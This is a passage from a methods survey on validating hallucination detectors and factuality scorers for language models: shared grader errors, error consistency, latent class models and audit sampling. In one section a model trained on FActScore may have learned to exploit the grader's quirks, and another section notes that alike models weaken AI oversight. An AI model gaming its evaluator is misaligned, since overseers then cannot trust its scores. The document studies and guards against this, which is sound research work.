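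*Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) shows that pieces of evidence can be combined by multiplying their likelihood ratios if the pieces are conditionally independent. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In the example, one scorer without the quirk has a ratio of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, in favour of a real result. Two such scorers have a combined ratio of about 20, and their agreement lowers the probability of an artefact to 0.05.

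The condition concerns probabilities, so using different equipment, materials or theories doesn't guarantee it, as the two thermometers in the sun showed. Stegenga and Menon give the example of mesosomes, structures that biologists reported in bacteria in the 1950s and 1960s. Researchers saw them with both light and electron microscopes, after several kinds of sample preparation. Others purified them and studied their function. Most scientists later concluded that mesosomes were artefacts, partly because of new ways of preparing the bacteria.

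Agreement can even count against a result. Suppose two scorers give these results, with invented probabilities:

| Which scorers support the result | If it is real | If it is an artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Only the first | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Only the second | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each scorer supports a real result with probability 0.6 and an artefact with probability 0.5, so support from either one alone is mild evidence that the result is real. But the two scorers are more likely to jointly support an artefact than a real result, so their joint support lowers the probability that the result is real from 0.50 to 0.43. Similarly, a teacher might suspect copying when two students who usually make different mistakes hand in identical answers.

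Stegenga and Menon argue that methods can safely rely on the same well-established theory, such as the physics of light. So two scorers can use the same program to split text into sentences if it rarely fails. Sharing an encyclopedia that omits many true facts is much riskier.

### Does agreement help without full independence?

Philosophers disagree about how strongly agreement supports a conclusion when full independence isn't possible. They mostly debate this about scientific models, which all contain false simplifications. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, criticised a defence of agreement among such models, arguing that the defence requires a kind of probabilistic independence that models can't have. A response, *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, accepts the criticism but argues that agreement can still raise confidence to some degree. High confidence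 is harder to reach and requires showing that every false assumption is independent.

This distinction applies well to factuality scorers. A fall from 0.50 to 0.47 is a real gain, but it doesn't rule out an artefact.

Jonah Schupbach's account of robustness gives a more practical test, which is that a second method helps if it could rule out a rival explanation for the results so far. Harris (2025) examines this account critically in *Robustness Reexamined*. Soler, introducing a 2012 book on robustness in science, draws a similar lesson from a chapter by Tom Nickles, that a system is robust only against particular kinds of failure. For a study of factuality scorers, this means naming the suspected quirk and asking whether the second scorer would have avoided it. Three published checks led to quite different answers.

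### Human ratings of whole biographies

To check whether they could trust FActScore as the standard for testing LUQ, Zhang and colleagues had three people rate 50 biographies by Yi 34B. The raters, computer science graduates from outside the project, scored each sentence from 1 to 3 after consulting reliable sources (Wikipedia was the suggested example). Their agreement with one another was 0.79 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with FActScore.

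The raters judged sentences themselves, so they could not have repeated ChatGPT's mistakes in splitting claims or a language model's tendency to associate a name with a nationality. The check therefore makes it unlikely that such errors produced most of the differences between biographies. It also supports the comparison of detectors, because seven detectors ranked in the same order by Pearson correlation under both sets of labels, and each correlation was only 0.02 to 0.04 weaker with the human ratings.

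The check is less informative about facts that Wikipedia omits, because raters who relied on Wikipedia would miss the same facts as FActScore. Like any correlation between scores for whole answers, it also can't show how accurate the labels on single claims are or whether the scores are too high or too low overall.

A rough calculation shows how hard it is to detect a shared bias from these figures. The correlation with human ratings was −0.69 for LUQ and 0.88 for FActScore. If the human ratings were exactly right and the two scorers' errors were unrelated, the scorers' correlation with each other should be about −0.69 × 0.88, or −0.61. The actual correlation was −0.73, which is stronger than the human ratings can account for.

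Either a shared bias or noise in the human ratings could explain the excess. For example, if the truth had a correlation of 0.91 with the human ratings, 0.96 with FActScore and −0.76 with LUQ, that would produce all three observed correlations without any shared errors. The three observed correlations alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and with only 50 biographies, chance could also account for part of the excess.

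### Training a model on its own test

A high score is more likely to reflect a scorer's quirks when developers train the model to score well. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, sampled several answers to each question from small Llama models, scored them with FActScore, and trained the models to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. They also measured the improvement with FActScore. A model trained this way could learn to exploit the scorer, for instance by choosing phrasings it tends to accept.

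To check for this, they hired people to count the facts and the errors in answers by Llama 1, before and after the training. These are the shares of facts judged correct:

| Answers | Judged by | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | people | 58.2% | 84.6% | 26.4 |
| Biographies | FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% | 25.2 |
| Medical answers | people | 66.2% | 83.8% | 17.6 |
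| Medical answers | FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% | 27.2 |

On biographies, the gain was as large in human ratings as in FActScore, which is strong evidence that the model had not simply learned to score well with the grader. On medical answers, the gain in human ratings was only about two-thirds as large as in FActScore. Some of the measured medical improvement may therefore be specific to FActScore, though chance could explain part of the gap. Human and FActScore accuracy levels also differ by up to 13 points, in opposite directions for the two kinds of text, so the two methods can agree about the improvement while disagreeing about how accurate the answers are.

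The human annotators received the title of the Wikipedia article to use. They could catch errors in how FActScore split the text into claims and graded them, but both the annotators and FActScore could mark a true claim as wrong if the article didn't mention it.

Tian and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to count the errors in each answer, and its average counts rose and fell with FActScore's. If GPT-4 relied on its own knowledge, as this task suggests, the agreement makes it less likely that gaps in Wikipedia explain the improvement. The agreement doesn't rule out a preference shared by both graders. Training made the models' answers plainer and less conversational as well as more accurate, and GPT-4 rated the trained Llama 1 as less conversational in 77.5% of 40 comparisons. If both graders accept plain statements more readily, both would overstate the improvement.

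Tian and colleagues conclude that the improvements do not come from exploiting their evaluation. The evidence supports this for most of the gain, but quirks shared by the judges could still account for a smaller part.

Another experiment in the same paper, which used no reference text in training, may be better evidence for uncertainty scores. A language model turned each claim into a question, a Llama model answered it 20 times, and the share of answers in the largest matching group became the claim's score. This method is close to the question-based detectors described earlier. Training on these scores raised the FActScore of Llama 1's biographies from 57% to 78% and that of Llama 2's from 70% to 85%.

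The training never used FActScore's grader, so the models could not have learned its quirks. The improvement therefore suggests that the confidence scores contain information about which claims Wikipedia supports. The gains on medical answers were much smaller, at 1 point for Llama 1 and 7 points for Llama 2.

Part of the improvement came from writing less. Correct facts in Llama 1's biographies fell from 13.8 to 10.6, and incorrect ones from 12.2 to 2.9. If the model also learned to leave out obscure facts, including true ones missing from Wikipedia, FActScore would count the loss of those true facts as removed errors. GPT-3.5 extracted the claims for both the training scores and the final evaluation, so the two were not fully separate.

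### A second grader for the same claims

Gemini 2.5 Flash was both a generator and the grader in the main study by Bouchard and colleagues, so it might have favoured its own text. To test this, Bouchard and colleagues drew 400 claims from each of four generators, 200 that Gemini had accepted and 200 that it had rejected, and had GPT-4o grade them again. The counts in the last two columns follow from the agreement rates and the share of claims that GPT-4o accepted:

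| Generator | Agreement | Kappa | Accepted by Gemini, rejected by GPT-4o | Rejected by Gemini, accepted by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.8% | 0.84 | 19 of 200 | 14 of 200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 0.78 | 21 of 200 | 24 of 200 |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 0.84 | 20 of 200 | 12 of 200 |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.3% | 0.80 | 32 of 200 | 7 of 200 |

If Gemini had been too lenient with its own claims, GPT-4o should have rejected unusually many of the ones Gemini accepted. It rejected 19 of 200, about the same as for GPT-4o's own claims and fewer than for GPT-4o mini's. The graders also agreed equally well on text by Gemini 2.5 Flash and text by GPT-4o. This is good evidence against a large self-preference, although samples of 200 are too small to rule out a difference of five or six percentage points.

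The kappas would probably be lower in ordinary data. The sample had equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, whereas Gemini accepted 65% to 79% of these generators' claims in the biographies. If GPT-4o disagreed at the same rates there, kappa would be about 0.74 to 0.79, which is still high and above the 0.63 to 0.70 that the researchers found for whole sentences.

But the two graders judged the same claims against the same Wikipedia articles. In the Varnholt example, both would read an article that never mentions the Halder Medal, so both would reject c5 even if she had won it. If the extractor had garbled a sentence, both would grade the garbled claim. On Campbell and Fiske's scale, this check is closer to reliability than to validity. It tests whether another model interprets the evidence the same way, and two language models may also make the same mistakes in interpreting it.

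Bouchard and colleagues argue that the remaining differences between the graders don't undermine their comparison of detectors. That is plausible, but agreement between labels doesn't establish it. Recomputing each detector's AUROC with the other labels, as Ilia and Aziz recommend, would test it directly.

### What 92% agreement allows

Even perfect knowledge of how often two graders agree does not reveal how often they are right. Suppose they agree on 92 of every 100 claims, as Gemini and GPT-4o did on GPT-4o's claims. Very different error rates fit this figure:

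| Per 100 claims | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 91.8 | 84 |
| Only the first wrong | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second wrong | 4 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 0.2 | 8 |
| **Agreement** | **92** | **92** |
| **Errors by each grader** | **4.2** | **12** |

With only two possible labels, graders who are both wrong always agree. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are their error rates and *s* is the share of claims on which both are wrong, then

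agreement = 1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂ + 2*s*

If the graders make errors independently and at the same rate *e*, then *s*, the share of claims both get wrong, is *e*², and an agreement of 92% gives an error rate of about 4%. But the graders would also agree on 92% of claims if each were wrong on 12% and both were wrong on 8%. If their errors were independent, graders with 12% error rates would both be wrong on only 1.4% of claims and would agree on 79%.

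Kappa doesn't distinguish these cases. If each grader accepts half of the claims, kappa is 0.84 in both columns, because it corrects for chance agreement but not for shared mistakes. Whenever two graders give different labels, exactly one is wrong, so graders who disagree on 8% of claims have an average error rate of at least 4%. The rate could be much higher, because graders can also agree on a wrong label.

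On data with equal numbers of correct and incorrect claims, label errors unrelated to a detector's scores would lower a true AUROC of 0.80 by about 0.025 in the first case and 0.07 in the second. Shared errors may also have a common cause, such as facts missing from the reference text. If that cause also affects the detector's scores, the labels could favour one detector over another.

Resolving the disagreements by hand would not reveal this problem. In both cases, a researcher would review 8 claims per 100 and correct one grader's label on each. Almost no errors would remain in the first case, but the 8 shared errors would remain in the second because the researcher would not review claims on which the graders agreed.

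## How to test whether two scorers are really independent

A detector and a factuality scorer can also agree because they make the same mistakes, so researchers have to list everything the two have in common, then change or check each item separately.

### What the detector and the scorer may share

| Shared component | A mistake it could cause in both | How the dependence would show |
|---|---|---|
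| List of claims | The extractor writes "designed a bridge in Munich", which gets low confidence and the label "not supported" | AUROC falls when the researcher removes claims that the original answer does not entail |
| Language model that scores and grades | The model associates the name Varnholt with Lübeck and accepts c2 without evidence | The detector loses more than its rivals when a model from another company does the grading |
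| Entailment model | "Worked on the Karsee Bridge" counts as support for c4 | AUROC falls when the researcher replaces the entailment model in the detector only |
| Reference text that was also training data | The generator repeats the encyclopedia's errors and omits what it omits | Labels from another source differ, mainly where they used to match the detector's scores |
| Labels used to train the detector | The detector learns which true claims the scorer tends to reject | The detector does better on its own scorer's labels than on anyone else's |

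Sharing a component does not always inflate the agreement between two scorers. In the study by Bouchard and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash graded its own answers, which could have made its stated confidence match its verdicts unusually well. But on biographies, stated confidence worked no better for Gemini than for GPT-4o mini or Llama 4 Maverick.

Overlap between training data and reference text is the hardest to remove, because developers routinely train language models on Wikipedia. One test uses errors that Wikipedia's editors corrected after the generator's training. The researcher labels the same claims against both the old and the corrected version of each article. If the detector gives high confidence to claims that only the old version supports, the old labels raised its score for accepting Wikipedia's mistakes.

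### Detectors trained on a scorer's labels

Probes and other trained detectors can learn a scorer's mistakes directly from its labels. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* trained its probes on Claude's labels. The study gives enough detail for a rough check of those labels. The researchers paraphrased Wikipedia passages, planted factual errors in them and had Claude label the results. Claude caught 729 of the 904 planted errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

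Suppose these rates also held for real answers, and the label errors were unrelated to the probes' scores. By the formula for unrelated errors, even a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of at most 0.82, whatever the share of hallucinated entities. The probes scored 0.87 to 0.90 on Llama 3.3 70B's LongFact answers, so at least one of the two assumptions must be wrong. Claude may label real answers more accurately, since a single error planted in an otherwise accurate passage could be harder to spot than the errors a model makes on its own. The probes may also have learned to reproduce some of Claude's mistakes.

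A crossed test could separate these explanations. The researcher trains one probe on labels from scorer A and another on labels from scorer B, which uses a different grader and source, and tests both probes on both sets of labels. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Tested on A's labels | Tested on B's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on A's labels | 0.90 | 0.80 |
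| Probe trained on B's labels | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Each probe performs better than the other on its own scorer's labels, so each has learned something specific to that scorer. If the first probe had performed better on both sets of labels, it would probably just be the better detector.

Supervised ensembles, which are classifiers that learn from labelled answers how to combine several uncertainty scores into one, carry the same risk. Chauhan and colleagues found that the best ensemble beat the best single detector in 30 of 32 settings, including all eight with long answers. In those eight, Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers and produced both the training and test labels. If Gemini rejected true facts that Wikipedia omits, an ensemble could raise its AUROC by giving more weight to scores that penalise rare facts, without finding any more real errors.

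They also trained ensembles on one set of questions and tested them on another, such as rivers and mushrooms. This changes the topic but keeps the same grader and encyclopedia, so it can't show whether the ensembles learned patterns specific to either. Two people checked 400 of the study's labels and agreed with Gemini on 98.8% and 96.2% of them. All 400 were for short answers that had a reference answer to compare against, and nobody checked the claims from long answers.

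### How often different language models make the same mistakes

A grader from another company helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined this in two large collections of multiple-choice results. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time in one collection (71 models), compared with 33% by chance, and 42% of the time in the other (349 models), compared with 13% by chance.

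Models from the same company or with the same base architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

To measure such overlap fairly, researchers have to allow for accuracy, because two accurate models are usually both right. Error consistency does this in the same way as Cohen's kappa:

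*k* = (*c* − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ)

Here *c* is the share of cases in which both graders are right or both are wrong, and *c*ₑ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Suppose two graders agree on 92% of claims. If each is wrong on 12%, *c*ₑ is 0.88² + 0.12², or 0.79, and error consistency *k* is 0.62. If each is wrong on only about 4%, *c*ₑ is 0.92 and *k* is close to 0. Unlike ordinary kappa, error consistency therefore separates shared errors from independent ones, but computing it requires the true answers.

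*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) extended this measure to questions with several wrong options. Nine models judged answers from 39 others without seeing the solutions, and gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, since better models also resemble good judges more, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be correct, but only 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B. Llama was the more accurate of the two on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

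Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. Those models are now old, so if the trend has continued, today's graders share more of their errors than the models in the study did.

A factuality grader usually has the source in front of it and chooses between two labels, so the closest evidence comes from tests of entailment. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one short text entails, contradicts or is neutral about another, and compared the results with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. This can be converted into an effective number of independent votes:

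effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong in 9.1% of these cases. If the models' errors had been independent, the shared answer would have been wrong in about 0.02% of them.

Choosing models from different companies barely reduced the correlation between their errors. The average correlation was 0.39 between families and 0.44 within them, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The correlation between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.52, so this pair would count as only about 1.3 independent votes. The regrading check by Bouchard and colleagues paired GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Flash,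 which is related to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These figures probably overstate the problem for factuality scorers. Many of the items were ambiguous, and at least 80 of the 100 people agreed on only 18% of them. Even on those clearer items, the panel had just 2.7 effective votes. A common shared mistake was choosing "contradiction" too often. When the right answer was "neutral", this mistake wouldn't affect a factuality scorer, because both answers become "not supported", but it would affect a detector that uses LUQ's formula, which treats the two differently.

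Two newer, small studies show similar patterns. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in 100 tutoring dialogues. They agreed more with each other (kappa 0.76 to 0.78) than with the human consensus (0.52 to 0.60). *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six cases in which every model gave the same answer and the answer key disagreed. The models were wrong in four of these cases, each time because of a shared convention. In one, they all gave an energy per mole when the question wanted it per gram.

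Shared errors are less common when a model has to invent a detail. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) asked models for academic references and checked whether they existed. Of the references that a model gave in only one of three attempts, 28.6% matched a real publication, compared with 88.9% of those it repeated. Of the titles that two different models both gave, 87.4% were real. Two models rarely invent the same title because there are so many possible titles, whereas a grader has only two possible labels. Comparing answers from different generators can therefore expose many inventions, even if comparing graders exposes few grading errors.

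### Changing one component at a time

The grader is the easiest component to replace:

1. Draw a random sample of answers and keep all their claims and confidence scores.
2. Have a grader from another model family label the claims again, using the same reference text.
3. Compute every detector's AUROC with the old labels and with the new ones.
4. For each detector, divide its lead over 0.5 with the new labels by its lead with the old ones.
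5. Resample whole answers to find out how precise these ratios are.

Step 2 alone is not enough, because graders who disagree on only 8% of claims could still produce AUROCs that differ by up to 0.16 on balanced data if they disagree on the claims that affect AUROC most.

The ratios in step 4 allow for differences in the graders' accuracy. If both graders' mistakes are unrelated to the detectors' scores, every detector's lead changes by the same factor. Leads of 0.28, 0.24 and 0.20 might become 0.21, 0.18 and 0.15, which only means the new labels are noisier. If the third lead fell to 0.08 instead, one of the two graders' mistakes are probably related to that detector's scores.

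The researcher can then return to the original grader and change the source it uses. In the invented example with 200 claims, replacing the encyclopedia with a search of the whole web reduces the entailment detector's lead by about 30% and increases the question-based detector's lead by 20%.

Another useful test is to vary how much of the source the grader reads at once. Godbole and Jia gave one grader, Bespoke-7B, the same documents whole and in chunks. When a claim's wording matched text spread over several chunks, more than 10% of labels changed to "not supported" on 8 of 11 datasets. A detector that penalises claims combining several facts would score better because of those errors.

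Splitting the answers differently produces a new list of claims, which both the detector and the scorer have to process again. A first step that takes less computation is to keep the old list, check whether the original answer entails each claim, and recompute AUROC without the claims it does not entail.

Changing the grader, source and splitting method together is a stricter test of whether a result holds up, but if the result differs, you can't tell which change caused it.

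### Checking claims by hand at every confidence level

No combination of automatic scorers can rule out a mistake that they all make, so people have to check claims too, including those on which the detector and scorer agree. The researcher groups the claims by confidence and label, draws a random sample from each group, and hides the scores and labels from the people checking. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), which is about AI systems that carry out tasks, likewise recommends auditing a random sample in which each item's chance of selection is known. If people check 50 of the 500 claims in a group, each checked claim counts as ten in the overall estimate.

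Interpreting the result takes some care. Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct claims and 70% of incorrect ones, whatever the detector's confidence. Per 100 claims at each level, the check would find:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 90 | 40 |
| Correct claims labelled "not supported" | 9 | 4 |
| Incorrect claims | 10 | 60 |
| Incorrect claims labelled "not supported" | 7 | 42 |
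| **Share of "not supported" labels that are wrong** | **56%** | **9%** |

The last row differs greatly between confidence levels even though the scorers share no bias. High-confidence claims are more often correct, so a larger share of the rejections among them are mistakes. The researcher should instead compare rejection rates across confidence levels separately for correct and incorrect claims. Here the grader rejects 10% of correct claims at both levels. If it rejected 5% at high confidence and 40% at low confidence, its mistakes would correlate with the detector's scores and inflate the AUROC.

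To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 30%, the researcher needs about 60 correct claims at each of the two levels, and more if the weights vary. Checking 300 claims would take about 25 hours at the pace of Fan's annotators, although biographies should go faster.

Ilia and Aziz show how to look for such patterns across several detectors. They converted each detector's scores to a common confidence scale, then plotted the answers that a grader had wrongly accepted or rejected. In one plot, GPT-5.4-mini's errors seemed to count mainly against the probability of the whole answer.

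Human checkers also make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that researchers who treat checkers' labels as the truth measure only how well a grader agrees with the checkers. A researcher who knows the checkers' error rates can correct for this, but only if the checkers' mistakes are independent of the grader's, given the true labels. Checkers who read only Wikipedia fail this condition if the grader uses it too.

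A check on one generator's answers may not apply to another's. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* argues that a grader's error rates can depend on the material it reads. For example, when Kim and colleagues used judges' own answers as the answer key, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

### Sorting the errors by cause

Once people have checked the sample, they can sort the errors they find:

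| Cause | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated falsehood | All five samples call Varnholt a civil engineer, but she was an architect | Label the claim incorrect, so that it counts against the detector |
| Gap in the source | She won the medal, but the article omits it | Relabel with a wider search |
| Bad split | The list contains "designed a bridge in Munich" | Remove the claim |
| Grader mistake | The article states that workers built the bridge to her plans, and the grader rejects c4 | Correct the label |

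The researcher can use the proportions to decide what to fix. If most errors are gaps in the source, a better grader won't help much. If most are repeated falsehoods, the labels may be fine, and the detector is missing errors that consistency checks can't catch.

Reviewing only the cases in which the detector and the scorer disagree favours the detector. Suppose the scorer wrongly rejected both c3 (confidence 0.6) and c6 (confidence 0.0) in the Varnholt biography. A reviewer who looks only at surprising labels will correct c3 but miss c6, which raises the measured AUROC from 0.89 to 1.0. Correcting both gives the true value of 0.80.

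### Averaging over several graders

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* proposes a method called SP-MoJI (selective prediction using a mixture of judges and instructions). The researcher labels the same answers with several combinations of model and prompt, computes a detector's AUROC separately for each set of labels, and averages the results:

AUROC(SP-MoJI) = (1/*K*) × Σₖ AUROC with the labels of grader *k*

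Keeping a separate AUROC for each grader, instead of having the graders vote on each label and computing one AUROC, lets the researcher see how much the AUROCs vary. Using four graders roughly halved the variation that comes from relying on one, and using more than about ten added little.

Averaging across graders makes the result depend less on which grader the researcher chose and makes it harder to pick a favourable one. But it can't remove errors that the graders share. If three graders rely on the same incomplete encyclopedia, they might give the entailment detector in the 200-claim example AUROCs of 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83. The average of 0.82 would look very stable, although the true value is 0.72. Unrelated label errors also bias AUROCs towards 0.5, and averaging doesn't correct this.

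In one experiment, graders shared a failure when judging text written to meet set constraints, a task where answers can be checked exactly. The graders compared each text with a reference text, even though a completely different text could meet the same constraints. Only the largest models, given a prompt adapted to the task, ranked the detectors at all similarly to the exact labels. Adding more graders with the original prompt would not have fixed the problem.

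### Estimating error rates without the truth

Medical researchers often have to evaluate diagnostic tests when nobody knows for certain which patients are ill. Latent class models address this by treating the truth as a hidden variable and working backwards from the pattern of results. For three graders, let π be the share of correct claims, *a*ᵢ the share of correct claims that grader *i* accepts, and *b*ᵢ the share of incorrect claims that it accepts. If the graders are conditionally independent, then

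P(all three accept) = π*a*₁*a*₂*a*₃ + (1 − π)*b*₁*b*₂*b*₃

The other combinations of verdicts have similar equations. Three graders can produce eight patterns, whose frequencies add up to 1, so only seven of the frequencies are independent. There are also seven unknowns, which makes a solution possible. The researcher must also assume that the graders are better than chance, because otherwise a solution with "correct" and "incorrect" swapped would fit equally well.

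Two graders provide only three numbers for estimating five unknowns. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two tests are enough if researchers apply them to two populations with different rates of the condition. That gives six numbers and six unknowns, provided each test has the same error rates in both populations. For factuality scorers, the two populations could be the claims of an accurate generator and those of a poor one. But according to the audit research, a grader's error rates may well differ between the two sets of claims.

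The assumption of conditional independence is the bigger obstacle, because it is what the researcher wants to test. Suppose three graders are all wrong on the same 8 claims in 100, and each is also wrong alone on another 4. All three agree on 88 claims, and one dissents on the other 12. If the errors are spread evenly over equal numbers of correct and incorrect claims, a model that assumes independent errors reproduces these counts exactly, but it estimates each grader's error rate at 4.2% when the real rate is 12%. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the errors are independent.

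*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues that language models share too much training data for the assumption to be safe. Without it, the verdicts alone can only narrow the error rates to a range. Kohli tried a model of this type, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, on the nine judges. On the main dataset it got 70.7% of items right, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote.

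Running one grader many times does not solve the problem either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) develops a latent class model for repeated ratings by one language model that accounts for the correlation between ratings. The method requires the language model to accept good items more often than bad ones, even if only slightly. The smallest language model in the study accepted about 88% of good items and 79% of bad ones, so a majority vote over its repeated ratings would usually accept both. The latent class model can use this small difference. But if a grader accepts a false claim every time, its ratings look the same as those for a true one.

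A few human labels help more than extra assumptions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small set of items that have both expert and automatic labels with a much larger set that has only automatic labels. The small set shows how the grader errs, and the large set makes the estimate of the overall failure rate more precise. Ilia and Aziz used a related model that treats the truth as hidden but includes a person's labels. It reports a range for each grader's performance, which shows whether the sample was too small.

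### Tasks with computed answers

If a program can compute the right answer, the labels contain no grading errors that could be related to a detector's scores. SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target), the synthetic benchmark by Amit and colleagues, is based on this idea. Its six main tasks are multiplying matrices, computing Kronecker products of matrices, predicting what a Python program returns, working out truth values in logic, converting a DNA sequence to its complement, and listing all the words of some category in a passage. Each task has one right answer made up of many small parts, such as the numbers in a matrix, and a program compares every part with the solution.

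Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Confidence scores were much better at ranking whole lines, such as the rows of a matrix, than single parts. A grader's mistakes can't explain the weak results for single parts, so token-probability detectors really do perform poorly on small units.

Reasoning improved accuracy but lowered AUROC. Compared with ordinary versions of the same models, the median AUROC fell by about 2% when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, by 5% in models trained to reason, and by 12% with both. Across models, however, accuracy and AUROC showed no clear relationship. This is consistent with label errors causing some of the low AUROCs that other studies found on accurate generators.

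SALT also shows how errors build up within an answer. When 15% of the earlier parts were wrong, the next part was right only about half the time. To test whether the earlier errors were a cause, the researchers edited the parts already written in the DNA task and had the model continue. Adding errors made later parts worse, and fixing errors made them better, though the improvement was smaller. The share of errors in the whole answer so far mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten parts. IUQ assumes that the effect of a doubtful claim fades with distance, and these results suggest that the fading it assumes may be too fast, at least for this kind of text.

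Exact labels still depend on a matching rule. SALT compares the parts by position, so if a model leaves out one item, every later item can count as wrong even when its content is right. Amit and colleagues found that more flexible matching raised accuracy, especially in the logic task, but they kept the strict rule because a right value in the wrong place is often useless in practice.

The larger limitation is that none of these tasks involves writing factual prose. They use material such as matrices and random DNA sequences, so they can't test what happens when an encyclopedia omits an obscure fact or a model has learned a popular misconception. The study also tested token probabilities and stated confidence, but not the comparison of sampled answers, which works best on biographies. Its line-level ranking of confidence scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the ranking on AIME, a mathematics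 competition, but agreed only weakly with the ranking on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of knowledge and reasoning questions.
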